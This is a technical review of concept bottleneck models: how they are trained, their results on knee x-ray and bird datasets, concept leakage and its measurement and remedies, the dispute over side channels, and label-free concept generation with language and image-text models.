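# Concept bottleneck models: label-free concepts, interventions and the robustness of concept predictions

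## How a concept bottleneck model works and how it is trained

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that makes its prediction in two steps. The first part of the network takes an input, usually an image, and scores every concept on a fixed list. The concepts are properties with ordinary names, such as "striped breast" for a bird or "bone spur" for a knee x-ray. The second part computes the final label, such as the bird's species or the severity of arthritis in the knee, from those scores alone. The intermediate values in an ordinary image classifier aren't tied to named concepts, so a radiologist who wonders whether a bone spur contributed to a grade of "severe" has no bone spur score to check.

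Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave these models their name and their general form. Write x for the input, c for the true values of its k concepts and y for its true label. The concept predictor g maps x to k concept scores, and the label predictor f maps the scores to a label, so the model's prediction is

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The layer that holds the k scores is called the bottleneck layer. Task accuracy is how often f(g(x)) matches y, and concept accuracy is how often g(x) matches c. Notation varies between papers. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) uses f for the first half of the model and g for the second.

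### From scores to a label, and back

A small invented model makes the arithmetic concrete. It tells two bird species apart by three concepts: striped breast (c₁), warm eyebrow, meaning a reddish or buff stripe above the eye (c₂), and white throat (c₃). Each score lies between 0 and 1, and f is a single linear layer:

margin = 2c₁ − 1.5c₂ + 0.5c₃ − 0.5.

The model predicts species A if the margin is positive and species B if it is negative. Suppose g gives a photograph the scores (0.3, 0.6, 0.8). The margin is then 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the model predicts species B.

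A birdwatcher can see from the sum why the model chose B, since the eyebrow term, at −0.9, was the largest in magnitude and counted towards B. If she can plainly see stripes in the photograph, she can also overwrite the striped-breast score, c₁ = 0.3, and let f compute the label again. With the other two scores fixed, the margin equals 2c₁ − 1, so the label changes to A once c₁ passes 0.5. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and found that they generally lowered the task error.

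Both uses depend on the label being predicted from the concept scores alone. Koh and colleagues contrast the bottleneck with two other designs that use concepts without this restriction. A multitask network predicts the concepts and the label side by side from shared layers. Its concept outputs may be accurate, but overwriting one does not change the label, because the label does not depend on it. In the other design, the label predictor receives the image as well as the concepts. Overwriting a score then affects the label, but the predictor may also get the same evidence from the image, and nobody can change one concept in isolation.

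Overwriting a concept score shows how the model's prediction responds to that score, not how changing the concept in the world would affect the outcome. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis closely enough to be a useful concept even if causing a knee to swell would not cause arthritis. A score that predicts its concept well may also carry other information about the input, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*.

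### Forerunners

The two-step design predates the name "concept bottleneck model". Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) used it in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as "bald", "smiling" or "wearing hat", ran them on both photographs, and passed the two lists of scores to a final classifier that made the decision. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of uncontrolled photographs, this cut the error rate by 23.92% relative to the best earlier method. To capture likenesses that are hard to put into words, they also built a second set of classifiers, which scored how closely part of a face resembled the same part of a particular reference person's face. The two sets together cut the error by 31.68%. The larger reduction is an early sign that a list of nameable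 traits leaves out some of what identifies a face, a difficulty that has stayed with the design.

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used the concept stage for a different purpose, to recognise kinds of animal for which their system had no training photographs. The system learned to detect attributes from other animals, and people compiled a table of the attributes of each new kind. Their dataset holds 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes, according to its download page, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (Institute of Science and Technology Austria, 2009).

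Networks trained end to end, from pixels to label, soon became more accurate than such systems. Koh and colleagues say this left a perception that one had to choose between accuracy and concepts, which they test with modern networks. Their method works with almost any architecture. They take an existing network, resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and add a term to the training objective that pulls each unit towards the annotated value of its concept. People have to annotate the concepts in the training images, but at test time the model needs only the image.

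### Three ways to fit the two halves

The training data are triples of an input xᵢ, its annotated concepts cᵢ and its label yᵢ. A loss function L measures how far a prediction is from the true value, and it may differ between concepts and labels. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the model on these triples, which differ in how much each half of the model can adjust to the other.

Independent training fits the halves apart:

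- g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ), a sum over images i and concepts j;
- f minimises Σᵢ L(f(cᵢ), yᵢ).

The second line uses no images, so the label predictor f learns how true concepts relate to labels without adapting to g. Only at test time does f receive scores from g in place of the annotations. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which covers finding defects in images of industrial products, notes that f then receives inputs with a different distribution from those in its training, which may reduce its accuracy. In the three-concept example, an independently fitted f would train only on strings of zeros and ones such as (1, 0, 1), which do not resemble scores such as (0.3, 0.6, 0.8).

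Sequential training fits g by the same objective, freezes it, and then fits f on its output:

- f minimises Σᵢ L(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ), with g fixed.

Now f can adapt to the errors of g. Suppose g scores white throats badly because throats are often in shadow. Fitting f will then tend to give that score a smaller weight, however useful an accurate score would be. g does not adapt to f in return, because the labels never affect g.

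Joint training fits both halves at once:

- f and g together minimise Σᵢ [ L(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ].

Here g also adapts to f. Training can move the concept scores away from the annotations where that improves label prediction, and the weight λ controls how strongly the loss penalizes this. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose bottleneck units need not correspond to anything. As λ grows very large, the concept loss alone determines g, and the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used held-out validation data to choose the λ that gave the most accurate labels while keeping concept accuracy high. They used 1 for x-rays and 0.01 for birds. A value that suits one dataset may not suit another. With λ = 0.01, the x-ray model's scores no longer lined up well with the annotated concepts.

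Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, summarize the usual view of the trade-off. Joint training often predicts labels best, but the concepts may drift from their meanings, which researchers call leakage. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to what people mean by them but suffers from the mismatch between training and test. Sequential training is a compromise between the two. Researchers have not settled on one method. Zhang and colleagues train sequentially. The anomaly-detection paper uses joint training because it performed about as well as independent training, with a slightly better detection score. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a study of annotation errors, uses independent training for its main experiments.

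### Knee x-rays and bird photographs

Koh and colleagues used two datasets that much of the later literature also uses. The x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-running study of people who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. It enrolled 4,796 participants aged 45 to 79 and x-rayed both knees every year, according to NYU Data Catalog's *Osteoarthritis Initiative*. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 x-rays from 4,172 participants, counting one knee at one visit as one x-ray. They split the data by patient, so no patient's knees appear in both the training and test sets.

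The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of severity. The ten concepts are also radiologists' ratings: bone spurs and sclerosis (abnormally dense bone) at four sites each, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. Koh and colleagues left out eight other findings that radiologists had rated, such as cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays and including them made the predicted grades less accurate.

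These annotations are incomplete because the Initiative assessed most of the findings only in participants who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work in assuming that the findings were absent and entered zeros. The concepts then could not distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades, which left a scale from 0 to 3.

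The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, which contains 11,788 images of 200 species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, had workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, mark 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups. The group for belly colour has 15 options. The marks are noisy because each came from a single worker with no special knowledge of birds, and where one worker called a belly "red", another called it "rufous".

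Koh and colleagues reduced the noise by taking a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species have after the vote, which left 112 concepts.

Besides removing noise, the vote gives all training photographs of a species the same list of 112 values, whatever the individual photograph shows. A bird whose belly is hidden behind a branch is still annotated with a belly colour, and where males and females differ in plumage, both are annotated with the majority's plumage. For such images, g can match the annotation only by inferring the concept from the rest of the bird, which comes close to recognising the species first. The vote also makes f's task artificially simple, since an independently trained f learns from at most 200 different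 concept lists, with no variation within a species. In OAI, by contrast, two knees of the same grade can have different findings, and the annotation records what the radiologist saw in each x-ray.

### What the first experiments found

Koh and colleagues started from ResNet-18 for the x-rays and Inception-v3 for the birds. Both are widely used image networks, and their weights were pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. On OAI, f was a small three-layer network, and on CUB it was a single linear layer. The standard network for comparison had the same architecture but was trained without a concept loss. Errors on OAI are root mean square errors (RMSE), in grades for the label and in standardised units for the concepts. Errors on CUB are the share of wrong answers.

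| Model in Koh and colleagues | Label, OAI (RMSE) | Label, CUB (error) | Concepts, OAI (RMSE) | Concepts, CUB (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.093 (probe) |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 0.162 | – | – |

On the x-rays, the sequential and joint models were at least as accurate as the standard network, with an RMSE of 0.418 compared with 0.441. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did roughly as well as the standard network trained on all of it.

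OAI is a favourable test for the method, however, because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so the concepts contain most of what the label depends on. The bottleneck models also learned from ten extra annotations per x-ray, which the standard network did not have. The multitask network had the annotations without the bottleneck, and its 0.425 differs from 0.418 by no more than the run-to-run variation. The gain over the standard network may therefore come more from the additional labels than from the bottleneck.

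Koh and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which a bottleneck ought to help. Let the input have d dimensions, let the k concepts be noisy linear functions of the input, and let the label be a noisy linear function of the concepts. Call the variance of the noise in the label a and that in the concepts b. Compare the errors of an independently trained bottleneck and of a direct regression from input to label, counting only the error beyond what the best possible predictor would make. As the number of training points goes to infinity, the ratio of the first to the second is at most

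(a·k/d + b) / (a + b).

With ten concepts, a thousand input dimensions and label noise ten times as large as concept noise, the bound is (0.1 + 1)/(10 + 1), or 0.1. It approaches 1 when there are nearly as many concepts as input dimensions, or when the concepts are much noisier than the label. Real x-rays and deep networks do not satisfy these assumptions, so the formula is only a possible explanation for the OAI result.

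On CUB the bottleneck did reduce accuracy. The standard network misidentified 17.5% of the birds and the sequential model 24.3%. The drop came from tying the units to the annotated concepts, not from narrowing the layer, since a standard network without the narrow layer had about the same error (17.3%). Joint training recovered about two thirds of the drop, with an error of 19.9%, because it could adjust the concept scores to help predict the label. The multitask network is arguably the fairer comparison here too, since it learned from the same annotations. Its error was 16.2%, which puts the joint model 3.7 percentage points behind it, compared with 2.4 behind the standard network.

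These figures show little of the expected penalty for independent training. On CUB the independent and sequential models differ by 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs. On OAI the independent model was worse, 0.435 against 0.418, but its results varied so much between runs that the two ranges overlap. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports newer CUB accuracies of 70.38% for independent and 69.87% for sequential training, so independent training is again slightly ahead despite its mismatch.

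The form in which f receives the concepts affects error on CUB more than the choice between those two schemes. For a yes-or-no concept, g first produces a logit z, a number without upper or lower limit, which the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts into a probability between 0 and 1. In the sequential and joint bird models, f takes the logits as its input. When Koh and colleagues connected f to the probabilities in a joint model, its error rose from 0.199 to 0.224. They suspect that the sigmoid makes the network harder to optimise.

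The concept scores were accurate, with an error of about 3% on CUB. Koh and colleagues compared them with linear probes, which are linear models that predict a concept from the internal activations of a network trained without concepts. The probes had an error of about 9%. Most birds lack most of the attributes, so a low error rate is easier to achieve than it sounds. The F1 score, which combines the share of true attributes found with the share of reported attributes that are true, is a better measure. The bottleneck models had an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.77 for the probes. On OAI, the best probe had an RMSE of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

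A network trained on concepts unsurprisingly predicts them better than one that was not. The comparison matters because probing was the main alternative for anyone who wanted explanations in terms of concepts. Probing has the further weakness that a probe may pick up a correlation in the activations that the network does not use, as Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) note in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey of concept explanations.

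Caltech, which distributes CUB, warns that the dataset's images overlap with ImageNet, so a pretrained network may have been trained on some of the test images. This affects the standard network and the bottleneck models alike, so it casts more doubt on the absolute accuracies than on the differences between them. Saralajew (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, advises against reading much into even the differences, because the annotations are so fuzzy. Joint training lowered concept accuracy in his audit, whereas in Koh and colleagues' table the joint model has the lowest concept error on CUB and the highest concept error of the three bottleneck models on OAI. Whether joint training harms the concept predictions evidently depends on the set-up.

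The 2020 results are now a historical baseline, but concept bottlenecks can still reduce accuracy. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.73% on CUB, better than Koh and colleagues' standard network, but with a different image network and different concepts. When the image features are the same, the bottleneck model is still less accurate than a plain linear classifier. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the paper's improved bottleneck model reached 85.47% and the linear classifier 91.30%. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the figures were 35.44% and 47.33%. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) reports no gap on CUB between a black-box network (81.7%) and a concept embedding model (81.8%), but the concept embedding model represents each concept by a whole vector instead of a single readable number.

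### Images without concept labels, and images altered on purpose

Koh and colleagues assume in their experiments that the concepts have been annotated and that the test images resemble the training images, except in one test with exchanged backgrounds. Annotation is expensive, and much later work has replaced the annotators with an image-text model, most often CLIP. Lee and colleagues describe CLIP as a pretrained network that places images and texts in the same vector space, so one can measure how similar an image is to a phrase. The similarity between a photograph of a bird and the words "striped breast" can then serve as a rough score for that concept, even if nobody has labelled the bird.

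An adversary can break the second assumption with an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image computed to alter a network's output. No pixel value may change by more than a limit ε (epsilon). On the usual scale of 0 to 255, ε = 4 allows each pixel to become at most four steps lighter or darker, which a person will rarely notice. Sinha and Zhang point out that an attacker can target either the label or the concept scores of a concept bottleneck model. In the three-concept example, an attacker who wants the answer "species A" only has to raise the striped-breast score from 0.3 to just above 0.5.

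## Leakage: when concept scores carry more than the concept

A concept score can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the image. Suppose g gives a striped-breast score of 0.83 to a photograph of a striped bird of species A and 0.97 to one of a striped bird of species B. Both scores correctly round to "yes". A label predictor that received only the rounded answers could not use this concept to tell the birds apart, but one that receives the raw scores can if g has learned to give about 0.83 to striped birds of species A and about 0.97 to those of species B. The score then contains information about the species that has nothing to do with whether the breast is striped, which is called leakage.

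Joint training favors such a code because it adds very little to the joint loss. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, a score of p for a concept that is present has a loss of −ln p, which is 0.186 for a score of 0.83 and 0.030 for 0.97. Koh and colleagues weighted the concept loss by λ = 0.01 for birds, so the difference of 0.156 adds less than 0.002 to the joint loss. The code can lower the label loss by much more, since going from an even guess between two species to 90% confidence in the right one lowers it by 0.59.

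Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested how much extra information a single concept score can carry. They trained knee x-ray models with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck and compared them with an "oracle", a label predictor that receives the radiologist's rating for that concept. The oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Because their scores predicted the grade so much better than the radiologist's ratings did, the scores must contain information beyond the concept itself.

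In sequential and independent training, the labels never influence g, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that these models do about as well as the oracle. Their figures for sequential training are less reassuring, because the sequential models' error was lower than the oracle's for nine of the ten concepts, in one case by 0.09.

### Predicting parity from concepts that never occur

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage occurs in sequential training, using a task designed so that the true concepts carry no information about the label. The task was to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as odd or even, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the true concept values were (0, 0) for every remaining image. With equal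 numbers of odd and even digits, a label predictor trained on those values would be right only half the time.

A small network with two hidden layers, g, first learned to output the probability of each concept. Then f learned to predict parity from the two probabilities. The full model predicted parity correctly for about 69% of the test digits.

The scores cannot reflect how much a digit resembles a 4, because g's training data contained no 4s. But g is still a smooth function of the pixels, and different images get slightly different outputs even when the correct answer is always "no". Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, the direction in which they vary most. That component alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy, so f only had to learn which small differences in the scores went with odd digits.

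Leakage can occur even when the concepts are meaningless. In a second experiment, the researchers divided the space of images with random planes and defined each "concept" as lying on one side of a plane. With one concept, parity accuracy was 55.8% from the true yes-or-no values and 59.2% from g's scores. With 100 concepts, it was 78.3% and 92.4%, while a similar network reached 99% directly from the pixels. High task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the listed concepts have much to do with the label. The same doubt applies to label-free models built on random words.

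The amount of leakage depends on design choices that seem unrelated to the concepts. On an artificial dataset with three concepts, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, while a sequential model reached 95.9%. When Mahinpei and colleagues passed the same model's concept scores through a sigmoid, accuracy fell to 89.5%, because the sigmoid squeezed together inputs that f could previously separate.

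### Scores that do not depend on the named part

A problem related to leakage is that a concept score may come from the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an output, for individual bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird in both the independent and joint models, and the maps for "leg color" missed the legs under all three saliency methods they tried. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often this happens, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

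Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, used a more direct test, which was to cover part of the image and see whether the score moves. Write M(x, j) for image x with the region of concept j blacked out. For each concept j they computed

|gⱼ(M(x, j)) − gⱼ(x)| and |gⱼ(M(x, j′)) − gⱼ(x)|,

where j′ is a concept located elsewhere in the image, and averaged over the concepts. If the tail-colour score depends on the tail, covering the tail should change it a lot and covering the head should not.

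| Model in Raman and colleagues | Change when its own region is covered | Change when another region is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free bottleneck, CUB | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Standard bottleneck, COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |

On CUB, it made almost no difference which part of the bird the researchers covered. When they blacked out the tail, the model still predicted the tail's colour, presumably from the head and body. The choice of what to cover made more difference on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons.

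Birds' features are correlated, so a predictor can make such inferences and still be accurate. Raman and colleagues therefore also drew images in which each position held a triangle or a square independently of the others. They searched for the change outside a concept's region that moved its score the most. Every model had perfect accuracy, yet such changes moved the scores by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. This test is severe because the search could alter the pixels outside the region without limit. In a milder test, which compared real images that share a concept but differ in other ways, the scores varied less when the training set contained more combinations of concepts.

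The majority vote on CUB works against this, since it leaves only one combination per species. Saralajew compared the voted labels with the original marks for each photograph and found that they agreed on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Some of the disagreement is annotator error, but restricting the comparison to marks the annotators were sure of raised agreement only to 84%. So a g that scored only what each photograph shows would match the voted labels about 82% of the time, far less often than Koh and colleagues' models did.

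Saralajew also trained classifiers to name the species from the original marks alone. The best reached 37.5%, while widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. The gap suggests how much of the reported accuracy comes from something other than the annotated concepts, although the marks are noisy and 37.5% is not an upper limit. Much of the extra information comes from parts of the image outside the body part that the concept names. When Saralajew replaced the image network with one that sees only small patches, the accuracy of predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts tended to rely on patches of the head.

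### Measuring leakage

Neither concept accuracy nor task accuracy reveals leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two models with different weights on the concept loss, using 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated scenes. Both models predicted essentially all the concepts and labels correctly. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, the first model's label predictor did as well as one trained on true concepts. The second model's accuracy was 67 percentage points below that benchmark, because its label predictor relied on information that the true values do not contain.

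Their measures of leakage use mutual information. I(a; b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and H(b) is the uncertainty about b to begin with. Write ĉᵢ for the model's score for concept i and cᵢ for its true value. The concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

If a true concept removes 30% of the uncertainty about the label and the model's score removes 70%, the leakage is 0.4. In the MNIST example the true concepts remove none, so everything the scores reveal about parity counts. The interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

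ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

ICL is positive when, for example, the scores for bill shape and wing colour are more closely related to each other than their annotations are. Averaging over concepts gives one CTL and one ICL value for the whole model.

An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), covers only leakage between concepts. For each pair of concepts, one trains a small network to predict the true value of concept j from the score for concept i, and records its AUC, a measure of accuracy that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. These values form a table π(ĉ, c). A second table, π(c, c), comes from repeating the exercise with true concepts in place of scores. For k concepts,

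OIS = (2/k) ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖,

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. A companion, the Niche Impurity Score, tests whether a group of scores that excludes concept j can jointly predict it.

Parisini and colleagues found the OIS unreliable. It was well above zero even for models that pass on only yes-or-no concepts, and it varied considerably when they recomputed it for the same model. On CUB, its correlation with the accuracy lost when true concepts replace the scores was 0.44, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.72 for CTL and 0.67 for ICL. Almudévar and colleagues got better results. They held back some of CUB's attributes and estimated how much the bottleneck values revealed about them. Across different kinds of model, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the OIS. The OIS may be good enough to rank very different designs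 but too noisy to choose between two versions of the same design.

Parisini and colleagues used their own leakage scores to trace leakage to four causes. The first is a small λ, although raising it never eliminated leakage in models that pass on real-valued scores. The second is a concept representation that can hold more information than the concept needs. Logits leaked more than probabilities, and concept embedding models, which represent concepts as vectors, can lose 90% of CUB's concepts with almost no effect on task accuracy. The third is an incomplete list of concepts, which increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. The fourth is a label predictor that is too simple. If the label depends on a combination of concepts that a linear layer cannot compute, joint training leads g to compute it and include the result in the concept scores. Practitioners often choose a linear layer because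 it is easy to read, but this choice can make the concept scores harder to interpret.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before f receives it, so that 0.83 and 0.97 both become 1. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez developed such "hard" models in 2022, including a version that predicts the concepts one after another so that each prediction can use the earlier ones. In Almudévar and colleagues' experiments, this version identified 75.5% of CUB birds, compared with 77.6% for an ordinary bottleneck. The loss can be far greater when the concepts contain little information about the label. On MPI3D, a set of images of objects on a robot arm, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.2%.

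Rounding concept scores to yes or no does not remove all the extra information. Eight yes-or-no values are enough to give each of CUB's 200 species its own code, and its voted labels supply 112. Saralajew points out that a concept predictor g that first recognises the species and then looks up its concepts can produce perfect yes-or-no answers that still identify the species. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by definition, but their leakage scores use the annotations as the baseline, so they don't count species information that the voting has already added to the annotations.

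Another approach adds a side channel of unlabelled units ψ(x) next to the concept scores, so that the prediction becomes f(g(x), ψ(x)). These units are meant to carry whatever information the concept list lacks, so that it doesn't leak into the concept scores. Havasi and colleagues also used a side channel.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether adding an unsupervised unit prevents leakage. They used artificial data with three independent concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least two are present, and annotated only two of the concepts. A jointly trained model with two units predicted the label almost perfectly (AUC 0.999, against 0.875 from the two true concepts), and each of its concept scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a third unit with no assigned concept reduced that AUC only to about 0.69, and the new unit did not consistently learn the missing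 concept. Adding many such units also creates a risk that the label predictor f will rely on them and largely ignore the concepts.

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the training objective itself. The concept loss rewards a score for containing its concept and does not penalise it for containing anything else, so a score that somehow encoded the entire image could satisfy it perfectly. In their view the usual training therefore never imposes a bottleneck. Their "minimal" model adds a penalty on I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), the information that bottleneck value zⱼ still holds about the image once the true concept is known. Under their assumptions this reduces to a squared distance,

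γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²,

where for a yes-or-no concept the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. All striped birds now share one target, so a systematic difference between the striped birds of two species adds to the loss. The model also adds random noise to each value during training, which blurs small differences.

The penalty worked best on artificial images. Almudévar and colleagues estimated leakage as the share of uncertainty about a held-back attribute that the bottleneck values removed, beyond what the true concepts reveal. On MPI3D, this share fell from 28.1% in an ordinary bottleneck to zero at the highest γ, but task accuracy fell to 24.9%, about as low as with hard concepts. On CUB, the share fell from 3.8% to 2.4% and accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the share barely moved, from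 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy dropped by about three points. Concept accuracy hardly changed on any of the three datasets. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy is not a defect because it came from information outside the concepts. That is fair where the aim is a faithful explanation, but the CIFAR-10 result shows that users can lose accuracy and still have most of the leakage.

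### When the concept list is incomplete

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) disputes the assumption behind all these remedies that leakage is a fault. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model confined to an incomplete list cannot be accurate. With 22 of CUB's 112 concepts, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with the same concepts and a side channel of 500 units identified 73.3%, and its concept predictions were almost as good (AUC 93.7%, against 93.9%).

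Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. Let R stand for the additional information that the model carries alongside the concepts C. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

which means that R supplies whatever the image reveals about the label and the concepts do not. The second, localisation, requires that what a concept tells us about the label sits in the part of the representation that a user overwrites when correcting that concept. To encourage both, training adds a further loss, L_int, which is the label loss after the true values have replaced all the concept scores. Without it, models with a large side channel hardly responded to corrections. With it, their accuracy rose as a simulated user supplied true concepts.

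The position paper also argues that nobody has shown a side-channel model to be less interpretable than a strict bottleneck. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models' label predictors. On average 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as the 4.5 shared by two strict models with different random starts. This comparison leaves out the combined effect of the hundreds of smaller weights on the side channel, which must matter a good deal if the channel accounts for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies to such worries that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a strict model only partially explains its predictions. But a strict model's prediction, even if it is often wrong, follows entirely from 22 scores that a user can read, while the side-channel model's prediction also depends on the side channel.

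Parisini and colleagues conclude the opposite, that a task does not suit a concept-based model if its concept list is incomplete and nobody can supply the missing concepts. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list, so the model may encode information about spread in the grade score. A clinician who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. Both sides agree that overwriting a concept score that contains leakage is dangerous. They disagree about whether the accuracy gained from a separate, well-trained channel justifies the risk. Espinosa Zarlenga grants that leakage can make corrections fail when test images differ from the training images.

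*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, weakens the case for such a channel. It proves that correcting a concept can increase the expected error by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. A label predictor can learn to use the side channel to compensate for a mistaken concept score. If the score is then corrected but the channel is left unchanged, the compensation no longer works and the prediction can get worse. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged in the position paper that the two conditions do not constrain how f uses its inputs, and the theorem confirms this gap.

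The experiments are more damaging, because they test the proposed training. L_int covers only the case where every concept is corrected, but a real user will correct a few. Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from CUB, trained side-channel models on each, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the label loss on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss at some point rose above its value before any correction. They then added a penalty for each correction that raises the loss, which reduced the share of such orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Task accuracy stayed at about 78%. The increases were small even without the new penalty, but they were larger when the concepts explained less of the label, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga recommends allowing leakage.

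## Generating the list of concepts without human annotation

Annotating CUB meant filling in about 3.7 million yes-or-no values. Annotating ImageNet's 1.28 million training images for 1,000 concepts would take more than a billion. Someone who knows the subject also has to choose the concepts. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) reduced the work by learning each concept from 50 pairs of example images, which could come from a different dataset. On CUB, an ordinary concept bottleneck needed 20 times as many annotations to reach a similar accuracy. But people still had to choose the concepts and find the examples.

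A label-free concept bottleneck model needs neither an expert's list of concepts nor concept labels. Usually a language model proposes the concepts, and an image-text model such as CLIP scores each image on them. Despite the name, fitting the label predictor f still requires images with class labels. The class names are also often the only information about the task that the language model receives.

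### Three questions per class

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, set the pattern that much later work follows. For every class they asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, for three things:

- the most important features for recognising the class;
- the things most commonly seen around it;
- its superclasses, meaning broader categories that contain it.

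Each request to GPT-3 included two worked examples of the desired form of answer. Every request was sent twice and the answers were pooled, because the output varies from run to run. For the ImageNet class "scuba diver", the request for features produced "a wet suit", "flippers", "a diving tank" and "a person wearing a scuba mask and breathing apparatus".

The pooled answers contain repetitions, class names and things that never appear in the images. Four filters remove most of these before training:

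1. Length: drop any concept longer than 30 characters. The last scuba diver answer has 53.
2. Restating the class: drop any concept whose similarity to a class name is above 0.85.
3. Duplication: drop any concept whose similarity to one already on the list is above 0.9.
4. Absence: average CLIP's scores for the five training images that match the concept best, and drop the concept if the average is below a cut-off. The cut-off ranged from 0.25 for the CIFAR datasets to 0.28 for ImageNet.

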